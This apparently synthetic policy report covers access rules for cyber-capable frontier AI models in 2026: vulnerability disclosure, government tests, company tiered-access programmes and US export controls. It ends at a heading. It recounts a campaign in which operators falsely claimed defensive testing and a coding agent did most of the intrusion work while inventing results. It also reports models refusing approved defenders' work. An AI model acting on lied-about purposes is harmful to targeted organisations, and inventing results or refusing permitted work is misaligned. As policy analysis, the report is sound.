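# National Rules on Access to Frontier AI and the Risk of Fragmented Cyber Standards

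## Frontier models, cyber capability and the kinds of access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. During 2026, the strongest of these models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, became able to find software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. A company or public body can use such a model to search its own systems for weaknesses before an intruder does; without one, it has to rely on weaker tools. Access, meaning both permission and the practical ability to use a model, has therefore become part of cyber security.

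Developers and governments use different rules to decide access. The United States has used export controls, which require a government licence to give foreign persons a product, technology or service. It has also set up a review of the most capable models before their release. The European Union has given its AI Office powers to inspect models. Britain tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. The Chinese state controls information about software flaws, while Chinese companies publish capable models for anyone to download. Whether these differences cause harm depends a good deal on what happens to a software flaw between its discovery and its repair.

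### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a manufacturer sells the same router to households, clinics and small firms in forty countries, and events follow a typical course. The router's login page copies a visitor's entry into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length, so a long entry overwrites other data in memory. This is a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use, and at first nobody knows about it.

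A researcher outside the company tries a very long password and the router crashes. A crash alone proves little, so she writes an exploit, which is code or input that turns the flaw into something an attacker would want, here full control of the router without a password. She could publish it or sell it. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the vendor privately and publishes only after there has been time to fix the flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the usual routes for reporting: directly to the vendor, through a bug bounty programme that pays for each valid report, or through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center. The researcher commonly allows a fixed period, often 90 days, before details become public. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one such find in 2024.

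The manufacturer reproduces the crash and accepts the report, and the flaw gets a number. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each disclosed flaw a single identifier, so that a hospital in Lisbon and a security firm in Seoul can be sure they mean the same one. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program issue the numbers, and large vendors such as Microsoft, Cisco, Huawei and ZTE do so for their own products. If a vendor is not an issuer or does not answer, the researcher can go to an independent issuer and publish without the vendor's cooperation. The issuer reserves a number and later publishes the record, usually on the day the vendor releases a patch (the corrected software) and a security advisory. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected products.

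The clinic's router is still open to attack at this point, because a patch protects only those who install it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old software with the new and see what changed. If an attacker had found the flaw first and was already using it when it became public, it would have been a zero-day. Mosk cites work by Jibunoh and colleagues in which zero-days went unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone had detected the attacks. Of the flaws Mosk studied, which were published between January 2024 and October 2026, only about 1% were known to have been exploited within two or three months, although that figure comes from catalogues that include only the attacks somebody noticed.

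### Why one capability serves both sides

Until a security researcher reports a flaw to the manufacturer, her work is nearly the same as an attacker's. Both have to read the software, guess where it might fail, test the guess and build an exploit. Mythos Preview follows the same steps. According to Mosk, the model takes a short instruction and access to a program, works through the code, tests hypotheses about weak points and returns a report with a working exploit. The exploit proves to a vendor that the report deserves an engineer's time, but it is also a finished tool for an attacker.

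The models are particularly good at finding memory flaws like the router's, because a crash confirms the flaw automatically and at almost no cost. Memory flaws made up about 17% of the CVE records published between January 2024 and September 2026. Missing permission checks and broken login logic are harder for the models, because an automatic test can confirm them only if whoever writes it knows how the software should behave.

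According to Mosk, Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy; Anthropic did not train the model for hacking. This suggests that a developer cannot easily leave the ability out of a model that is good at programming. The developer can add training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests, but these safeguards depend on guessing the purpose of a request, and people lie about their purposes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign in which operators whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told its coding agent that their work was defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. It achieved only a small number of intrusions, and it invented results often enough that the operators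 had to check them by hand.

Attackers and defenders share the capability to find flaws, but defenders have more work left once they find one. An attacker needs only one unpatched router, while a defender has to get a patch written, tested and installed everywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that the immediate problem may be models finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

### What the tests of Mythos Preview measured

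Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it first to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The best public evidence on its abilities comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

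Each exercise isolates one skill, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack running from first reconnaissance to full control. A human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold in the network. Mythos Preview finished the whole chain in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later checkpoint of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 runs. The later checkpoint also solved a second network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed to solve. One product name had therefore covered two noticeably different levels of capability within weeks, which matters for anyone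 drafting rules.

The Last Ones is an easy target in several respects. It has no defenders or defensive tools, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included the attack path. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests a narrower skill, writing exploits. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. An attacker is in a similar position the day after a patch comes out. The benchmark uses 16 markers to measure how far the exploit gets, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview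 reached 57.2% of the available markers, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%.

The size of the lead depends on who runs the test. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 markers out of 16 (roughly 62%) and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 (roughly 34%), according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in its own software, which may explain why its results differed. The gap is smaller in *ExploitGym*, an academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, where Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. On CAISI's own collection of capture-the-flag problems, GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%.

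Sources disagree on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models, which bears on whether holding it back was justified. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out in May that AISI had found the two models comparable and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. Mosk, by contrast, puts Mythos Preview well ahead of every other model of the period. The results are compatible with a position between the two. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, the same as the first Mythos checkpoint, and both models scored so close to perfect on the longest of AISI's shorter-form tasks that those tasks could no longer separate them. Mythos Preview leads on every test of exploit writing, though by varying margins. Schneier's point about public access also needs qualifying, because CAISI ran its capability tests with the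 developers' outer filters switched off, and the public gets GPT-5.5 with those filters on.

### Capability at the end of 2026

Newer models have since surpassed these results. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI places both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in mid-November, at the "Critical" level for cyber security in its own risk framework. The closest thing to an independent check on this self-assessment is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December.

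Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much better security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately build an attack path into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The models were given only the goal of recovering the scrambled form of the research zone's administrator password. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every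 time. AISI had not expected any public model to solve the network in 2026.

Several conditions favoured the models. Their cyber safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the network, one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was inactive, and the software had no patches from September 2026 or later. A misconfigured router in the test network also let the models reach internal servers without first breaking in from outside. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cyber security, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* attributes the warning to the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, who added that the test gave no evidence of a model evading a capable security team. He still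 advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems within hours, not days.

Frontier models' cyber capability is growing, though the exact rate is less certain. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate is rough because it relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, but even at a much slower rate, a rule written around one spring's best model would look dated by the next.

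### Closed and open-weight models

All the models that led these tests are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through a service that the developer or a cloud partner controls. The developer can check who a customer is, filter requests, watch for abuse and end a customer's access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) and run the model without the developer's continuing permission.

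The difference is clearest in the safeguards. CAISI distinguishes model-level safeguards, which come from training, from system-level safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers. A downloaded model comes without the developer's system-level safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove the refusals trained into the model, so CAISI treats its tests of open-weight safeguards as a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

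Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, has since finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. According to Diario TI, the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the capability seen in Zero Energy during 2027. If that is right, restricting a closed model gives defenders some months to prepare, and how they use that time matters more than how strict the restriction is.

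### Three kinds of access

Arguments about "access to frontier AI" often conflate three kinds of access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, separates them. Governments want to see and assess a model. Independent evaluators want to test whether it is safe and secure. Defenders, the companies and researchers who protect computer systems, want to use it to find and fix flaws. Some bodies fit two of these categories. AISI, for example, is part of a government and also evaluates models.

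Timing matters to governments, evaluators and defenders for different reasons. A government that hopes to warn its hospitals and power companies needs to see the model before release. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the American government can get a voluntary preview ahead of any trusted partner (an organisation approved to use a restricted model before, or instead of, the public). An evaluator needs the model early enough for its findings to influence the release, and again whenever the model changes. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, only days before the launch, and published its results about two weeks after the launch. Defenders need access before attackers, then steady access because they write new code every week. They can lose that access quickly. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to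 its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the company cut off every customer to comply.

Access also varies in depth, meaning how far into the model a user can get. A defender needs enough computing allowance to search large bodies of code and a way to connect the model to that code, but does not need to see the model's inner workings. An evaluator also needs to be able to attach its own tools, carry out long runs, and know something about which safeguards are active. Nobody has settled how much access evaluators need. RUSI observes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Some security researchers in the companies' own programmes do not know what type of access they have received. Governments may want documents as well as the model, and the EU's AI Act provides for both.

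A tester has to switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it can do at its most dangerous, but leave them on to learn what a member of the public could get out of it. CAISI tested both ways in its July assessment. Looser safeguards are usually better for defenders, since a model that refuses to write an exploit also refuses to supply the proof that a flaw is real. Developers deal with this through tiered access, in which vetted users get a more capable or less restricted model than the public.

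A country can therefore have one kind of access without another. Britain's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the test gave a British router maker a warning but no tool for searching its own code.

### When different rules become fragmented rules

RUSI describes the present standards on access as fragmented, because each laboratory sets its own terms case by case and governments are adding theirs. Used that loosely, the word covers nearly any difference between two countries, including many that hurt nobody. Three questions give it a stricter meaning:

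- Can one actor obey both rules?
- Does one authority accept the other's test or report?
- Does a rule deny some defenders a tool that others have?

A "no" to either of the first two questions, or a "yes" to the third, counts as fragmentation. The June order against Anthropic is a clear case under the third, because it was based on nationality and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. For the second, the ideal is mutual recognition, where one authority agrees to accept another's tests, certificates or reports as meeting its own rules. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) goes some way towards this, because both authorities endorsed one set of results from a joint test, but neither promised to accept the other's work in future.

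China's national vulnerability database is a good example of a harmless national difference. It follows its own practices alongside the CVE system, but the two overlap heavily. Mosk counted 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products published between October 2025 and September 2026, and 94% of them had a CVE number and also appeared in the American database. A router maker in Shenzhen, for example, can file in both places. The shared number lets readers of one database find the same flaw in the other, so defenders don't lose any tools. The remaining 122 flaws appear only in the Chinese database, which leaves a real but small gap for foreign users.

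China's 2021 disclosure rules require vendors to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and bar sharing the details with overseas organisations other than the vendor. If the faulty login code came from a component that a dozen router makers in several countries also use, good practice would be to bring in a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, so that all of them could prepare patches before the flaw became public. A researcher in China who found the flaw could report it to the foreign company that makes the component, but not to the coordinator. As a result, the other router makers may learn of the flaw later than they should. The conflict is between Chinese law and professional custom, so the researcher would break no foreign statute by not telling the coordinator.

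## How companies decide who may use their cyber-capable models

A defender who wants a restricted model must satisfy the company that built it before any government's rules apply. Developers have widened access to their models in stages since at least 2019, when OpenAI worried that its text generator GPT-2 would help people mass-produce misleading text. OpenAI published a small version in February of that year, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. Everyone then had access to the same model, and OpenAI could not withdraw it. Under tiered access to closed models, by contrast, vetted users may keep access to a version that the public never gets.

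### Access by invitation

Anthropic initially chose the users of Mythos Preview itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Anthropic and eleven other launch partners: Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Participants could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

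Mosk points out that all the launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. They make much of the software and equipment that other firms depend on. The list was sensible if the aim was to repair the most widely shared code first, because a fix in Windows or Linux can protect people who have no part in Glasswing. It left out the independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products to earn bounties. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined.

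On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners, Anthropic estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a clinic would not affect that many people, but an attack on the company that makes its router might. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic judged the potential harm, because it declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

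Chinese and Russian companies could not have joined at any stage, because Anthropic does not offer its services in either country. In September 2025 it also closed a route that subsidiaries abroad had been using. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China. This would exclude a router maker in Munich with a majority owner in Shenzhen. An executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

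Anthropic argued that governments can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff want, and that the companies might use its models to train competing ones. China's disclosure rules lend some support to the first argument, because a Chinese vendor that used Mythos to find a flaw in its own product would have to report it to the ministry, probably before a patch existed. But the ban also denies a tool to people who defend widely used products because of who owns their employer. This is a form of fragmentation that a private company created without any government order.

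### Access by application

Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June. Companies cannot select that many users by hand, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now take applications. OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing began. Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in the spring, expanded it into three tiers on 6 October, and said it would move Glasswing's members into the top tier.

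Suppose the router maker's engineers want to confirm a suspected memory flaw in the login page. Anthropic's public models will review the code and help patch known problems, but their filters may block attempts to prove the flaw is exploitable. The router maker's administrator therefore applies for Defense Access, the lowest tier in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). She supplies the firm's legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. She also attests that staff log in with more than a password and that the firm replaces its API keys (the credentials programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. An independent researcher can apply for the same tier with a government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie.

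The router maker may also have a red team, employees who attack its own systems with permission. If they want to develop exploits, the firm needs Red Team Access, which has stricter requirements. The firm must run background checks, control the devices its testers use and show that it has a working security programme, for example through a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. The team needs professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report, and someone with authority over the systems must approve each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access is for the riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government and sets no target date for a decision.

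A company's approval of a user changes what its models will do for them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows this using a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered a scanner for affected versions. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a local server. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate its policy but are weaker evidence of how reliably the models follow it.

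Even with trusted access, GPT-5.5 blocks credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass data destruction in every tier. Both companies also warn that their models will sometimes refuse approved users' requests. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across frontier models.

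OpenAI introduced two new tiers that month under Daybreak, a suite of security products it had launched in May. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders and describes Daybreak Red as the tier that provides specially trained models. GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red, to be more capable as well. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations already in Red need further approval to use the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

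| Tier | Work it permits | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users each, after a review with the US government |
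| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Approved defenders, including individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, confirming exploits, security testing | Defenders with a separate approval |

### Monitoring and loss of access

A developer can catch misuse only if it can see what users do, so both companies restrict zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no record of a customer's requests or the model's answers. Anthropic requires retention by default and has people review what its automated filters flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support that review, so Bedrock customers can join only if they already have an exemption from retention. Daybreak does not grant zero data retention by default either, according to OpenAI's guidance for applicants.

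This condition is harder for some defenders than for others. A foreign cyber agency that uses one of these models to look for weaknesses in its own network may leave a record of them with an American company. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but in early December that service was not yet generally available.

Users can lose access through misconduct or an administrative slip. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Using the model to serve customers without approval is grounds for removal. If a firm in an upper tier exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the extra permissions until it is back within the limit. OpenAI gave individual users until 1 October to adopt stronger account security and a physical security key.

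Some people say they lost access without knowing why. In the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user describes passing verification, using the service for a day and then finding the account ineligible. These reports are unverified, and the cause may have been a technical fault, but a fault would disrupt an urgent investigation as much as a deliberate removal would.

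### Europe's wait for Mythos

The choice of partners became a diplomatic matter within days of Glasswing's launch. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it, whereas Britain's AISI had already run its own tests. ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company.

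*Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, a Decoder article that relays these interviews, doubts that European regulation was the reason. Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice and was in contact with its AI Office. The article attributes the outcome to the lack of a European body able to work with the developers at the technical level of AISI, which had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models. That may well explain why Britain got to evaluate Mythos and Germany did not, but it does not explain why European banks and utilities were absent from the list of launch partners, since JPMorganChase did not need a national testing institute to become one.

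Over the following weeks, Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access. Three Japanese banks had reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests that Washington had some influence over who got access, though it doesn't prove that the Treasury arranged it for the banks. Elly Rostoum writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Anthropic had asked to admit more trusted organisations and that the White House opposed an expansion on security grounds. Anthropic may therefore have refused EU regulators partly because the US government opposed wider access.

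OpenAI took the opportunity and said it would give the EU access to its latest model. The French developer Mistral was reportedly discussing its own cyber security model with European banks. On 22 May, Anthropic said it would work with the US and allied governments to bring in more partners, and the June expansion followed eleven days later. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the Financial Times named France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden among the countries covered. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says the newspaper also reported that ENISA and NATO had received access.

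ENISA had waited about eight weeks. Its new position was not very secure, because later in June the American export-control order led Anthropic to cut off all customers' access to Mythos 5, the successor model which the company had just offered to Glasswing's members.

OpenAI has since gained many public-sector users in Europe. It says it has given its cyber models to ENISA, France's ANSSI and national agencies in Germany and Poland, among others. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to find and fix flaws in civilian infrastructure that is under constant cyber attack. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. Its researchers tested the findings on real devices and reported them to the manufacturer, which released fixes. The researchers then confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks they had already observed.

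The largest of these arrangements is with NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks. OpenAI says NATO has used as many as 300 billion tokens a month, 6,000 times the maximum budget for one run of AISI's expert exercises. This is heavy use, but it is weak evidence of how many flaws NATO has fixed. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in Crossed Swords, an exercise in November. The exercise trained people to supervise agents in cyber operations, so the arrangement covers more than searching code for flaws.

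### Did rivalry widen access?

OpenAI and Anthropic initially took different approaches to deciding who should get access. A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that access would expand to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued for objective criteria and automated checks, and said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". At the time, Anthropic was admitting about 50 organisations it had chosen itself. By October, Anthropic had published criteria, opened a tier to individuals and set a two-day target for decisions, which brought its system much closer to OpenAI's.

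Competition probably contributed to this. Anthropic's customers had an alternative, and OpenAI made its offer to the EU while Anthropic was still refusing. The companies have also competed on subsidies. In August, Anthropic created a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for users such as local governments, infrastructure operators and community banks. Both companies value these subsidies at prices they set themselves, so the sums overstate what the subsidies cost them.

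Causes other than rivalry could also have widened access. Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to release models of this class broadly once its safeguards were good enough, and it expected competitors to catch up within 6 to 12 months. As comparable models spread, a company gains less by withholding its own. Rivalry also cannot explain why Glasswing's original members included Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors in frontier AI.

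A firm that wants both companies' models has to describe its work twice and keep up with two sets of security rules, both of which changed several times in 2026. Anthropic's approval does not carry over even between two accounts of the same customer. The rules do not conflict, since a firm can satisfy both companies at once, but the duplicated work burdens a small security firm more than it does Cisco.

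This affects a clinic indirectly, because it is likely to buy its security from an outside firm. Anthropic requires that firm to get a separate approval for each service it sells, and does not yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI's standard terms forbid reselling the model or building it into products for outside customers, although selected partners may do so. Competition has therefore eased access more for organisations with their own security teams than for those without.

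### Should companies be the gatekeepers?

Companies have been quick to decide who gets access. Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. In the weeks after the announcement, the White House was still debating an executive order on frontier models. The developer also knows its model better than anyone else. It can see which legitimate requests its filters block, and it can loosen those filters for one group of users while keeping them the same for the public.

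Vetting also helps against people who lie about their purposes, as the attackers did in the 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations. A company that asks for a business registration, certified staff and a named team has evidence it can check, whereas a model has little evidence beyond the request itself. A determined state could still set up a plausible front company or steal an approved firm's credentials, which is presumably why both companies emphasise account security so heavily.

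Critics object both to how these decisions are made and to companies being the ones who make them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO he found it deeply concerning that technology companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks. Rostoum describes Anthropic as "behaving like a regulator" because it sets the terms of access and disclosure. A public regulator would normally have to publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and answer to a court. When Glasswing began, Anthropic gave outsiders little more than a list of twelve names and a general account of its aims.

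That criticism is weaker now for the lower tiers, where applicants can read what evidence they need, but it still applies to the more political judgements. In October, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the model's capabilities or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns, but Anthropic does not say how it weighs them. A company in a country without close ties to the United States could meet every technical requirement and still not know whether it would get access. If Anthropic refuses, the published rules allow the applicant to reapply after seven days but do not provide for an appeal to anyone else.

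The companies also profit from the system they run. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and argues that selective access lets both developers restrict dangerous capabilities while charging for them. The conflict of interest is sharper in the market for security software. Anthropic sells Claude Security and OpenAI offers Codex Security, both of which scan code for flaws and propose fixes, and the two companies also decide which other security vendors may build on their strongest models. None of this shows that either company has refused a competitor for commercial reasons, and Glasswing did admit CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks at the start. However, a smaller vendor that Anthropic turns down has no way to find out whether the reasons were commercial.

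In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. So far it has brought in only the US government for its own top access tier, and the government now helps review applicants from every country.

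## United States control over foreign access

A foreign customer approved by an American developer has access only as long as the US government allows it. Until recently the government seldom intervened, because its controls on AI mostly covered chips. A hospital in Lisbon, for example, could use an American model over the internet without anyone needing a licence. Between January 2025 and June 2026, two administrations extended those controls, first to the weights of the largest closed models and then to the use of a model running on its developer's servers.

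### The Diffusion rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence for export. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations, which are authorised by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Starting in October 2022, BIS tightened its controls on advanced chips bound for China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put model weights on the control list for the first time.

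The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain. It did not cover open weights. An operation is a single step of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take almost four months to perform 10^26 operations.

The rule also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under an American arms embargo faced a near-total restriction, and all others faced caps on the computing power they could import. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls these national caps unprecedented. Some allies in the middle tier criticized the rule.

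Model weights are a file, so copying them to a data centre in another country fits the ordinary idea of an export fairly well. A foreign customer who uses the model remotely receives only its answers, and the Diffusion rule did not restrict that use.

Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), but on 13 May the Trump administration's BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the subsequent policy as non-enforcement, which leaves some doubt about whether BIS ever formally removed the text. The administration did not replace the rule, and by June 2026 no rule in force specified which models needed a licence. The 2018 statute and the wider regulations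 still applied.

### The "is-informed" letter

BIS can impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that he confirmed the letter to Anthropic had not gone through such a review.

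Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed that letter on 12 June 2026. It applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and to foreign persons everywhere, including those in the United States. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose, but engineers on work visas and companies incorporated abroad do.

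The letter relied on two legal powers. The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department had never used this power before, according to an export-control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

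That regulation is a poor fit for the letter's broad scope. The letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world, so a clinic in Portugal needed the same permission as a Russian intelligence service. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for imposing such a broad requirement on that basis.

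### Is remote use an export?

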